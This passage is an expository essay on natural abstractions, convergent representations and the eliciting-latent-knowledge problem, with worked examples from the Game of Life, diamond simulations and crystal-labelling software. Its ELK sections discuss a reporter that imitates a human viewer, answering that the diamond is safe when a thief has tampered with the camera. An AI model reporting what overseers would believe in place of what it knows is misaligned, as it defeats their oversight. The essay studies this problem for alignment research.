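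*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two models that differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2^50, about one in a quadrillion. By the measure the theory uses, their distributions are about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them round to the other's view. That distance is tiny compared with a million-bit message, but the entire message is a natural latent for Alice, while Bob has one that is empty. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

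Some readers of the post denied that this is a defect. They argued that Alice and Bob believe very different things about the channel, and that one short scientific paper can rightly change how a researcher divides up a whole subject. That seems fair, but it means closeness in this sense can't be what makes two models translatable.

Building each latent by resampling, as in the redrawing procedure from the previous section, partly fixes the problem. Alice's latent then has a tiny chance of containing noise, and Bob's has a tiny chance of containing the message. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they usually carry, but the implications of any given value differ by at most about 100 bits. The post proves a general bound of this kind, which gets worse as the number of variables grows and which the post describes as mediocre.

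### Agreeing on the parts

Alice and Bob must also divide up the world in the same way. If you cut a picture of a bicycle into patches, most patches of the frame show its colour but few show its shape. If you separate the picture into red, green and blue layers, each layer shows the shape but none shows the colour. The two divisions make different facts redundant, so Alice and Bob could each find a good natural latent and still be unable to translate one into the other. Wentworth's rule of dividing by place works well enough for objects in a room, but not for the contents of a book.

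Even when the division into parts is agreed, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 each determine the same quantity exactly and are independent given that quantity. If every combination of X1 and X2 has some chance of occurring, the only quantity they can both determine exactly is a constant. Noise gives almost every combination some chance of occurring, so in practice natural latents are approximate.

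Wentworth and Lorell expect good approximations where slow and fast processes separate. If one component of a system's state hardly changes over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the slow component is a natural latent between the states at the start and end of that period. A diamond on a pedestal fits well because it can stay put for years, while the details of the air around it get scrambled in nanoseconds. But a room can also contain drifting smoke and a slightly swinging lamp, which may neither stay fixed nor get thoroughly scrambled over the period being modeled.

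### Facts that no part contains

The *exclusive-or* of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Let X1 and X2 be two fair coin flips. Knowing either flip alone gives you no information about their exclusive-or, but knowing both determines it. Information theorists call this *synergy*.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that another model will include such a fact. Since the two flips are independent, a model with no latent predicts them just as well. If we add a third part, X3, that is always the exclusive-or of the other two, any two of the three are independent, so the only redundant variable is a constant. But the three together are not independent, so a constant can't be a mediator. The system therefore has no natural latent, even though it follows an exact and simple law.

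"These two gloves match" is an everyday example of a fact like this. If you have seen only the left glove, you don't know whether it matches the right one. "This key fits that lock" is similar, as are many other judgments that two things are the same or different. People use these concepts constantly, so redundancy can't be all that makes a concept useful.

"Dog" may be partly of this kind. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since the same carbon atom in the same state could be in a cat or an elephant. The animal is a dog because of how its atoms are arranged. If we use bigger parts, though, "dog" is highly redundant. The front half of a dog is recognisably a dog, as is the back half, and almost every cell with a nucleus contains a copy of the dog's genome. A diamond is an even easier case because its crystal pattern repeats every few atoms.

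This reply works for dogs because they happen to be full of repetition, which a machine built with atomic precision might lack. If the position of one arm is compatible with several tasks, you may have to see most of the machine to know what it is doing. Someone also has to choose the size of the parts, and for dogs we choose it knowing what a dog looks like. A theory of where concepts come from would have to identify the right parts without relying on that knowledge.

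### Versions without probabilities

A particle simulation has one microstate and no uncertainty about it, so a theory built on probabilities doesn't fit it very naturally. Another version of the theory replaces entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Two strings share information if it takes less code to produce both together than to produce each separately. The proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* carries over to this version almost word for word. If M and R satisfy the corresponding conditions for the same data, a short program computes R from M.

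In this version, Alice and Bob need the same data but no longer have to agree on any probabilities. However, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and doesn't account for running time. Programmers often start a particle simulation by drawing the atoms' velocities from a random-number generator, which computes all its numbers from one short seed. If the rest of the starting state also has a short description, the shortest program for either half of the simulated room contains the seed, the setup and the laws of motion. Those few lines of code would then be a natural latent between the halves. They determine where the diamond is, but finding it from them requires running the whole simulation.

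*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) uses the same mathematics but takes exclusive-or as the model for concepts. Hu calls a set of parts a *determination* if a short program can recover any one part from all the others. A concept is one part of such a set, and a person's whole experience can be another. This condition alone rules out very little, because you can always complete a determination by adding a copy of everything else. Hu therefore adds a penalty, *excess information*, which counts the extra bits needed to describe experience in separate parts, so that natural divisions are those with little duplication.

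This allows for the facts that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem misses. Hu also penalizes duplication between parts, whereas Wentworth and Lorell treat it as the mark of a shared concept. Hu's account of communication assumes that both people use the same procedure to grow a concept from a small seed, such as a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee doesn't depend on how Bob arrived at his latent, so it is the stronger result where it applies.

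### Models that act and remember

The theorems so far are about fixed sets of observations. A system that guards a vault also acts, observes the results and updates its model of the room. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies when such models must resemble one another. A *transducer* is a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and produces outputs, possibly at random. Its *interface* is the list of probabilities it gives to every output sequence for every action sequence.

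Machines with the same interface can differ internally. A machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs only two states, but it could also use four states arranged in a ring. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state machine, and Cifuentes calls this kind of merging a *reduction*. If every machine with a given interface reduced to the same small one, they would all have a common core.

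This fails for transducers in general. Cifuentes gives a simple interface whose machines have no common core, even if the reductions are allowed to be inexact. Any single machine has an error of at least 1/2 relative to at least one of them, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Identical behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that models share a structure, even approximately.

The result is better for *linear* transducers, in which the hidden state is a list of numbers and each step multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Earlier work showed that the smallest linear transducer for an interface is unique, apart from the choice of coordinates. Cifuentes proves that this uniqueness holds approximately when two interfaces differ slightly. If a finite list of numbers is enough for one interface, and a second interface differs from it by a small enough amount ε, then the smallest transducer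 for the second reduces to the smallest transducer for the first with an error of at most 2Γε. The constant Γ depends only on the first interface and may be large. The theorem covers only the smallest transducers, because the error has no uniform bound for bigger ones.

*Predictive* transducers fall in between. Their hidden state contains no information about the future that isn't already in the past actions and outputs. Each interface has a unique smallest predictive machine, but two interfaces can be arbitrarily close while their smallest machines remain far apart. This happens when the interfaces behave very differently after some extremely unlikely history, much the same problem as in the million-bit channel. Cifuentes gets a stable result by comparing the interfaces after every possible history, however unlikely. In one three-state example, the result holds as long as the difference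 between the interfaces is below 1/12.

This applies to trained networks only if they contain transducers of the right kind. Experiments have found some evidence of predictive transducers inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones. He suspects that networks would favour linear transducers because a network's internal states are already lists of numbers. If so, a linear map should translate between the internal states of networks trained on similar data. He proposes testing this on data generated by a known linear transducer.

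The particle simulation is not a predictive transducer, because its microstate includes facts that past video could not reveal, such as a thief waiting in the corridor before any camera has seen him. If the simulation has finitely many states, we can rewrite it as an enormous linear transducer, which reduces exactly to the smallest one with the same interface. But if the interface consists only of actions and video, the smallest transducer keeps only information that could affect future video. It would keep track of a diamond that might come back into view and drop one that no possible action could bring back into view.

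## What it costs to read a diamond off a particle simulation

A reporter that finds the diamond among the atoms is no help if training never produces it. The labels alone won't favour it, because a reporter that imitates a human viewer gives the same answers on every scene that people can check. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalties on the reporter itself, for instance on its length or its running time. Training would then minimise

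error on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins, so it matters which of them is cheaper.

### How the direct translator could cost more

A penalty on length seems at first to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. To answer even one question about a video, the human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. If we train a separate reporter for each kind of question, each direct translator needs only a few definitions.

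The human simulator, a program that imitates a person watching a video, would stay the same length even if the predictor became a million times bigger, because its length depends only on the human. The direct translator, which reads the predictor's variables, might have to grow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that counts the people in a room. This is easy if the predictor's variables stand for solid bodies. If they stand for molecules, then atoms, then fields, each extra layer plausibly requires more complicated functions, and the translator could eventually become longer than the human simulator.

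They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. So for physics, they worry only that translation might take more code than a model of a human, and they give no figures for either. They think other mismatches, which aren't a matter of scale, could have the same effect.

Penalising running time raises a similar problem. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and most questions involve many of them, the direct translator will be slow however little it does with each one. But it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work everything out from the video. Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on running time more hopeful than a penalty on length. A training set full of hard puzzles might make the human simulator slower than the direct translator, provided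 the translator can solve the puzzles. An encrypted message in the video wouldn't help, because neither could decode it.

### A world with short rules and many cells

An appendix to their report makes the argument more precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead. The predictor uses these rules. Its internal state is a collection of possible histories of the whole grid, each with a probability, and it discards any history that conflicts with the observations.

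The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. An "A" has a count of four and stays still, and a "D" has a count of five and moves diagonally. Objects that collide become "Active", their label for anything that grows and shrinks unpredictably. An Active object emits a D on 2% of steps. In the grid, a D is the five-cell pattern that enthusiasts call a *glider*.

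Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the five-cell pattern, checks each history for it, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator works out the block counts and reports how strongly a person who saw them would believe that a D will be there.

The translator is tiny when objects have five cells, but its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store every cell of each pattern and compare it with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. They also assume this about the work of reasoning from the counts, since people who deal with bigger objects would make coarser observations. For large enough objects, the human simulator could then be both shorter and faster, so penalties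 on length and running time would favor it over the translator.

The short rules also defeat another penalty. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it finds the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, it will produce gibberish when connected to a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor. We could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and producing gibberish when connected to any other. The description makes it longer, but not by much if the predictor consists of a few simple laws applied to a huge number of atoms.

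However, a good predictor also has to encode which starting arrangements are likely, including the arrangements of atoms that make up people, so its description has to include all its information about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

Size matters for two more proposals. One penalises reporters for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, since the theft comes before the last frames of the video. But if reading each additional variable takes a lot of computation, a reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond will be there *or* the viewer will believe it is. It will then answer wrongly when a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out.

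The other proposal penalises reporters whose answers are inconsistent across many scenes. To pass this check, a bad reporter needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But if the human's model has size N and the predictor's has size 10^12 × N, an intermediate model of size 2N might be enough to find the same mistakes with much less computation. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes this problem worse, because good small summaries of the room would make such an intermediate model possible.

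### Counting the operations for one carat

The Game of Life argument depends on patterns that a translator has to store and check cell by cell. This is fair for running time, since changing one cell of a moving pattern usually wrecks it. It is less fair for the translator's length, because repeated parts don't have to be stored cell by cell. The Caterpillar, a moving pattern from 2004 with nearly 12 million live cells, consists largely of repeated parts, and its designers used a program to assemble it. A diamond is even more repetitive, and it is still a diamond after losing a billion atoms.

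The simulator stores six numbers for each of the diamond's 10^22 atoms, three for position and three for velocity, or 6 × 10^22 in total. Nearly everything the diamond's owner cares about can be described with 183 numbers. Position, orientation, velocity and rate of spin take three each, and so does each of the 57 flat faces of a standard brilliant cut. Apart from flaws and impurities, almost everything else is the jitter of individual atoms.

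Chan and colleagues describe the same kind of saving in a computer chip. You can usually replace the electrons with voltages at various points, and then the voltages with an idealised logical circuit, and still predict what the computer does almost as well. This partly answers the argument about layers. If each layer has at most half as many variables as the one below and needs about the same work per variable, then adding layers above the first makes the translator longer but at most doubles its running time.

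The translator also has to recognise that the atoms form a diamond, which it can do by checking each atom's nearest neighbours. In diamond, each carbon atom has four nearest neighbours, all carbon, about 1.54 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In graphite, which is also pure carbon, each atom has three, about 1.42 ångströms away. In moissanite, a common imitation diamond, each carbon atom's four nearest neighbours are silicon atoms about 1.89 ångströms away. Cubic zirconia, another imitation, contains no carbon. Materials scientists have long used more elaborate versions of this test to label crystal structures in simulations.

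Simulation programs usually sort atoms into small cubes, because they need to find each atom's neighbours to compute the forces on it. If the cubes are 2 ångströms wide, an atom's nearest neighbours are in its own cube or one of the 26 around it, and in a diamond these contain about 37 other atoms. Computing one distance and comparing it with a threshold takes about nine arithmetic operations, so testing an atom takes about 330. The times below are for a computer that does ten billion operations a second.

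| Task | Atoms tested | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every atom in the stone | 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 | 10 million years |
| Test a random sample from the stone | 1,000 | 3 × 10^5 | 33 microseconds |
| Search a 60-cubic-metre room at points 1 mm apart | up to 6 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^13 | 33 minutes |

The sample identifies the stone nearly as well as the full scan does. If one atom in a hundred had the wrong neighbours, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about four times in 100,000. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours, but only about one atom in ten million is at the surface. The average position of the sampled atoms gives the centre of the stone to within about a twentieth of a millimetre.

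Velocity is harder to get from a single snapshot because the atoms jitter, as they do in the gear. You would have to average the velocities of about two billion atoms to get the stone's velocity to within a centimetre per second. It is quicker to locate the stone twice, a second apart.

A thousand atoms would be enough for a hundred-carat stone too, because the crystal repeats the same arrangement throughout. The test therefore takes no more computation when the simulation has more atoms, so the argument from size fails for this question. A minute of high-definition video has about three billion pixels, so a human simulator that reads each pixel once does about 9,000 times as much work as the sample test before it starts to imitate anyone's judgment. It could skip most of the pixels, so this comparison doesn't prove that the direct translator is faster. If you know where the pedestal is,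 you don't need to search the whole room, which would take much longer than reading the video.

The human simulator can also reuse a rule that the predictor needs anyway, the one that turns electric charge in the camera's sensor into pixels. Without this rule, a simulation of atoms produces no video. The rule is a coarse-graining, just like the test for diamond. In the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues assume that what people observe is easy to work out, since people design their own observations.

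The neighbour test is short as well as fast. It needs only an element, a number of neighbours, a distance and a tolerance, which take a few lines of code for a stone of any size. A model of a person who can interpret video would be far longer, so for this question a penalty on length should favour the direct translator. To follow a particular diamond, the translator can record the index numbers of 1,000 of its atoms when the owner puts it on the pedestal, and look up where those atoms are later. This would find the stone in the thief's pocket and detect a swap for another real diamond.

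However, the diamond is close to a best case. A person has no simple repeating unit, so a program that counts people would need definitions that lead from atoms through molecules and cells to bodies. The program could probably still work from a sample of the atoms, but nobody has written those definitions or knows whether they would be shorter than a model of a human mind.

### States that are not lists of positions

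All of this assumes that the simulator stores atomic positions as plain numbers and that the reporter can locate them. A program could make the same predictions from a state that looks nothing like a list of positions.

Compression is a fairly mild obstacle. A simulator has to update its atoms at every step, so it must either decompress its state or contain rules for working with the compressed form, and a reporter can reuse either. Some compressed forms make the diamond easier to locate. Physicists often describe a crystal as a sum of waves running through the whole stone. That sum includes a uniform shift that moves every atom by the same amount, so three numbers give the stone's location, although finding one atom's exact position would require adding up about 3 × 10^22 waves.

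Encryption is much worse. Cryptographers have schemes for adding and multiplying encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a simulation could in principle run entirely on encrypted atoms. In some schemes, still far too slow for practical use, a key reveals only one chosen function of the data. A predictor built this way could reveal the video and nothing else. Its state would still determine where the diamond is, but no feasible reporter could work it out. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a predictor, since encryption would add a huge amount of computation without improving the predictions.

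Standard information theory ignores this difference, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only what a limited reader can extract. They start with a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f takes in data x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty any permitted reader can achieve:

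H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

(Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no single best reader.) The *usable information* is the amount by which seeing the data reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Readers may always ignore the data, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

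Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time. A reader with no data has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is there. If the best permitted reader sees plain coordinates, is 99% confident in its answer and is right 99% of the time, 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is 0.92 bits. If the coordinates are securely encrypted and no permitted reader can do better than guess, the usable information is practically zero.

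In ordinary information theory, processing data can never increase the information it contains about something else. But processing can increase usable information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decryption, because any realistic reader learns far more from a message than from its encrypted version.

The choice of readers matters even without encryption. Suppose V contains only readers that take weighted sums of the atoms' coordinates. They can compute the centre of the stone, which is an average of positions, but they can't compute the distance between two neighbouring atoms, because that requires squaring. A slightly more capable set of readers could distinguish diamond from graphite.

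X can also give a lot of usable information about Y while Y gives almost none about X, because some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Xu and colleagues suggest that effects are usually easier to predict from causes than causes are from effects. This supports the hope that penalizing running time will favor the direct translator, which starts from the atoms, over the human simulator, which has to reason backwards from the video. But the human simulator only has to reason as well as a person does, which may be easy.

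Measuring usable information wouldn't tell us which reporter we have. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the same measure, notes that its estimates assume the data used to find the best reader and the data used to test it come from the same distribution. In the vault, the distributions differ because people can label only the simple scenes, but the reporter also has to work on the sophisticated plans.

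Quantum mechanics raises a different problem. An exact quantum state assigns an amplitude, a number used to calculate probabilities, to every possible arrangement of the particles instead of listing their positions. Even 300 particles with two possible states each need 2^300 amplitudes, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A conventional computer therefore can't store the general quantum state of a diamond and has to approximate it. Many simulations of materials treat the atomic nuclei as particles with definite positions, which again gives a list of positions to read.

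A quantum computer might hold a better approximation, but a reporter couldn't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring every position would destroy much of it. The reporter could instead compute the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is on the pedestal, and measure only that answer. If the answer is nearly certain, the measurement barely disturbs the state. If the state is a superposition of rooms with and without the diamond, the result is random, with probabilities set by the weight of each answer in the state. The reporter could no longer track the diamond by numbering its atoms, because identical carbon atoms can't be individually labeled in quantum mechanics.

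### Finding the test in the first place

The definition of usable information assumes the best reader in the permitted set, even if nobody knows which one that is. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, notes that when the readers are neural networks, researchers can't necessarily find the best one. They train a network and use that instead.

The neighbour test shows how much harder a test can be to find than to run. It runs in 33 microseconds, but people had been recognising diamonds for thousands of years before eighteenth-century chemists showed that they are made of carbon, and William and Lawrence Bragg didn't work out the arrangement of the atoms until 1913, using X-rays. Blind search wouldn't have helped, because a test that fits in 1,000 bits is one of 2^1000 possible strings of that length. A penalty on length or running time applies to the finished reporter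 and doesn't make it easier to find. Training might therefore never reach the direct translator, even if it had the lowest penalty of any reporter.

Christiano and colleagues suggest searching with a partial description. Suppose the predictor works in terms of quarks. We don't know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but we know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and that they occur in the Earth's mantle, so we could search for any function of the quarks that fits these facts. A few facts might be enough to single out diamonds, and we could then check the result against everything else we know about them. But "a person would believe this is a diamond" may fit the same facts, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a simple description could always exclude it.

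The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a related method. Scientists watch two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would be alive and B would be alive 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing that it consists of five cells. They then train a model to predict the readings, and the model happens to do this by filling a grid at random and running the game's rules.

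To find the glider, the Alignment Research Center looks inside the model for an explanation of the coincidence. Treating every cell as independent predicts only the chance rate. Adding that a certain five-cell pattern sometimes appears, and that usually nothing gets in its way, predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but is forty times the chance rate. A new case then counts as a glider if the same explanation applies to it. The Center expects the method to work equally well for finding a strawberry in a model based on quantum field theory. But it had no general procedure for deciding how far an explanation covers a new case, and the basic version of the method would flag a glider from an unusual source as an anomaly.

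The Center's method and the neighbour test can disagree about what a diamond is. The Center's method would not count an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry as a strawberry, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason, namely that a machine copied them. The post's author first thought this was a flaw, then decided it was the right result. By the same reasoning, a laboratory-grown diamond might not count if the training data contained only mined ones, although its atoms would pass the neighbour test and jewellers sell both kinds as diamonds, at very different prices.

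A predictor with limited computing power might do some of the discovering itself. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also use the Game of Life as an example. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn which kinds of object appear and how they behave, and this can take a longer program than the rules themselves. They call the amount of structure such an observer can learn *epiplexity*, defined as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a given limit on computation. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a good random-number generator, even if a short seed produced it.

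The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' appendix is an unlimited observer that tracks every possible history of the grid. Someone who wants to find gliders in it has to discover them from scratch. A limited predictor couldn't follow every cell, so it might already have a variable for gliders, and the reporter would only have to find that variable. But Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. A limited predictor of the vault would have to learn some summaries of the room, but those summaries might not include the diamond.

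## Experiments on simulated matter

In a simulation, researchers know the whole microstate, so they can compute a large-scale variable from it and check the result against something they already understand. Wentworth's 2021 plan would have done this without choosing the variable in advance, by measuring what information travels across a realistic simulation. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the hoped-for end product a "thermometer for abstractions", a program that could take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard format.

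What he actually ran was much simpler, a test on a random network of variables that doesn't represent any particular material.

### A network of 50,000 variables

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2021), each variable is a weighted sum of a few neighbours plus Gaussian noise. Wentworth placed the variables on a plane and linked only nearby ones, so most pairs are many steps apart, as in real matter. He had in mind a solid object whose small chunks push on each other while heat jostles them.

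He picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and asked how many numbers are needed to summarise all the information the first contains about the second. In a network like this, that number can be calculated from the table of covariances between the two neighbourhoods. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits the table into channels. Each channel pairs a weighted sum of variables from the first neighbourhood with one from the second, and the channel's singular value measures its strength. One summary variable is needed for each channel with a strength above zero.

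Wentworth did this twice, from the same starting neighbourhood to two different distant ones. These are the strengths of the first four channels, as fractions of the strongest:

| Channel | To neighbourhood 2 | To neighbourhood 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Third | 3 × 10^-7 | 0.0003 |
| Fourth | 2 × 10^-9 | 3 × 10^-9 |

He doesn't trust anything below about 10^-8 in a calculation like this, because of rounding errors. That leaves probably three summary variables in each case, and at most seven or eight. The first two were almost the same for both destinations, with correlations of about 0.996. When he enlarged the starting neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the number of summary variables didn't, so the summary isn't just a list of the boundary variables.

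The count of three depends partly on the computer's precision. A weak channel can still carry useful information if its noise is equally weak, and this calculation can't distinguish such a channel from a rounding error.

Wentworth also chose the weights and the layout. With low weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and with high weights, one giant pattern dominates the network. He set the weights at the boundary between the two, reasoning that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere. When he replaced the flat layout with a random graph in which any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables, and whether they matched for different destinations was "hit-and-miss". The compact result therefore depends partly on the spatial layout, although real matter also has a spatial layout.

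The random-network result is evidence for abstractability in one convenient kind of system, but it can't be evidence for human-compatibility because the network contains no objects for people to recognise. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* guessed that the most important summary variable would be roughly the average over the neighbourhood, and the next roughly the difference between its top and bottom.

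Wentworth had hoped to handle more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. According to his September 2021 project update, this plan failed because of chaos. A chaotic system's path leaves any small region, makes a big loop and comes back close to where it started. What happens on the loop helps determine which information survives, and an approximation limited to the region misses it. He turned to theory instead, and by the end of the update he felt "very close" to a program that would take in a low-level simulation and return its abstractions.

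No such program has followed. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth reports that he and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics and got nothing notable. They wanted a fluid simulator that would work out its own large-scale variables, which people now do by hand. They also spent three or four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside an image-generating network, but it "did not work very well". According to the 2022 update, an earlier attempt had gone "quite well", but it used a small network trained on handwritten digits. Wentworth later said the two attempts were about equally successful. The first time, he was satisfied if anything in the image moved in a natural way, whereas the second time he wanted to move one person's head.

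The 2025 update still uses a box of gas as its main example. Its open problems include how to derive large-scale laws from small-scale ones and how to represent the summaries. It reports no test on simulated matter, so the central experiment of the 2021 plan remains undone. The evidence from realistic simulations comes from research on other problems.

### How software recognises a crystal

Materials scientists usually start instead with crystal structures they have already chosen, and want to label every atom in a simulation of millions by structure. The neighbour test for diamond in the previous section is a crude version of what their software does.

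One widely used method, *common neighbour analysis*, looks at how an atom's neighbours connect to each other. In copper, for example, each atom has 12 nearest neighbours. The atom shares four neighbours with each of these 12, and those four form two separate bonded pairs. If this holds for all 12 neighbours, the atom is in a face-centred cubic crystal, the arrangement you get by stacking oranges in one particular order. A second stacking order, hexagonal close packing, gives a different pattern for six of the 12.

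Each atom in diamond has only four nearest neighbours, too few for this analysis to work directly. OVITO, a popular program for analysing simulations, therefore also looks at the neighbours' neighbours. Each carbon atom has 12 of these, in the same arrangement as the 12 nearest neighbours of a copper atom. The program runs the usual analysis on them and labels the central atom "cubic diamond". If the 12 fit the second stacking order instead, the atom belongs to hexagonal diamond, a rare related crystal.

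Heat is the main difficulty because the method uses a cut-off distance to decide which atoms count as neighbours, and atoms that vibrate across it get the wrong label. Diamond is an easy case at room temperature because its bonds are stiff. Its atoms vibrate by about 0.04 ångströms in each direction, so the distance between two neighbours varies by about 0.06 ångströms. The nearest neighbours are 1.54 ångströms away and the next ones 2.52, so a cut-off of 2 ångströms is about half an ångström from either group, or about eight times the variation.

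Soft metals near their melting points are much harder. Larsen, Schmidt and Schiøtz (2016), in *Robust Structural Identification via Polyhedral Template Matching*, got rid of the cut-off. Their method takes a fixed number of neighbours, 12 for the copper arrangement and 14 for the one in iron, and wraps them in the smallest convex solid that contains them all. It then checks whether the corners and edges of this solid connect in the same way as those of a stored template. If they do, it rotates and rescales the atoms to fit the template as closely as possible and measures the remaining error:

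RMSD = minimum over s and Q of √[ (1/N) × Σ |s·v_i − Q·w_i|² ]

Here v_i are the positions of the N atoms relative to their centre, w_i are the template's positions, s is a scale factor and Q is a rotation. The atom gets the label of the template with the smallest error.

Larsen and colleagues report that the method is reliable even near the melting point, but every label still depends on an error cutoff that someone has to choose. In their benchmark, an 88,737-atom piece of iron with a copper-rich inclusion, the method labelled some atoms as simple cubic. All of them were in disordered spots that fit that template badly, but better than any other. The first version had five basic templates and none for diamond, but OVITO's current version has a diamond template. Because the method ignores scale, it gives silicon the same label as diamond, so they have to be told apart by element.

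Neural networks now do this job with many more templates. Kwon, Sadigh and colleagues (2025), in *A probabilistic framework for crystal structure denoising, phase classification, and order parameters*, trained a network to give every atom a score for each of several hundred known structures. The network can also move the atoms towards higher-scoring positions, which removes much of the thermal noise. They trained it on crystals from a public database, after moving the atoms at random by up to about 0.15 ångströms in each direction.

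On a set of 7,746 structures of 403 types, the network identified the right type more than 99.9% of the time, with or without noise of 0.15 ångströms. A version without information about the atoms' elements was right about 96% of the time on a smaller set of pure elements. For silver with 0.4 ångströms of noise, the raw scores split the atoms among several wrong structures, but every atom got the correct label after a few rounds of nudging. Accuracy stayed at 100% up to about 0.5 ångströms, beyond which the crystal had effectively melted.

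Kwon and colleagues also removed 10 of the 432 atoms in a simulated iron crystal. Template matching mislabelled some atoms next to the gaps, whereas the network labelled every remaining atom correctly and gave those near the gaps lower scores. The network usually beat both older methods on high-temperature simulations, though template matching did better on some tightly packed structures when the network had made only a few corrections. The network has to choose among many near-identical stackings, while template matching chooses among only two or three.

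These numbers support the claim that a large-scale fact can be easy to compute from noisy atoms. They provide little evidence about whether the fact is natural, because people supplied all the structures. Kwon and colleagues took theirs from a catalogue of known crystals and kept only those that researchers had seen in at least ten compounds. *Non-classical nucleation pathways in stacking-disordered crystals* (2021), a study of how crystals form, likewise describes template matching as less sensitive to heat than neighbour analysis but still in need of reference structures.

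Even what counts as noise depends on examples. *Cross-Temperature Defect Identification in Atomistic Simulations via Multi-Level Domain Alignment* (2026) uses a network to remove thermal vibrations from hot crystals before a second program looks for defects. The network's training examples have to include defects, such as two atoms squeezed into a space meant for one. Otherwise it would presumably not learn to distinguish the extra atom from a large vibration. Its output also varies somewhat from run to run.

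### Keeping what the surroundings reveal

Physicists who study magnets have a method that uses no templates and is close to what Wentworth proposed. It belongs to the *renormalization group*, a family of techniques that replace small-scale variables with larger-scale ones, step by step, and keep whatever governs behavior over long distances. Traditionally, a physicist has to guess the larger-scale variables.

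Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, had a neural network find them. They divide a system into a small block V, its distant surroundings E, and a buffer zone in between. The network computes a few numbers H from the block alone, and training adjusts it to make

I(H : E)

as large as possible, where I is the mutual information. The buffer stops H from filling up with details that matter only next door.

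Their first system was the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They gave the network blocks of 2 by 2 spins and let it keep one number per block. It learned to weight all four spins equally, so the number shows which way most of them point. Leo Kadanoff proposed this variable in the 1960s, and physicists have used it ever since. When the network could keep four numbers, it copied the four spins.

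Koch-Janusz and Ringel then replaced each block with its summary and repeated the process up to four times, starting from grids of 128 by 128. From the results, they located to within 1% the temperature at which the magnet loses its overall direction. They also estimated a number that describes how quickly correlations spread near that temperature. They got 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

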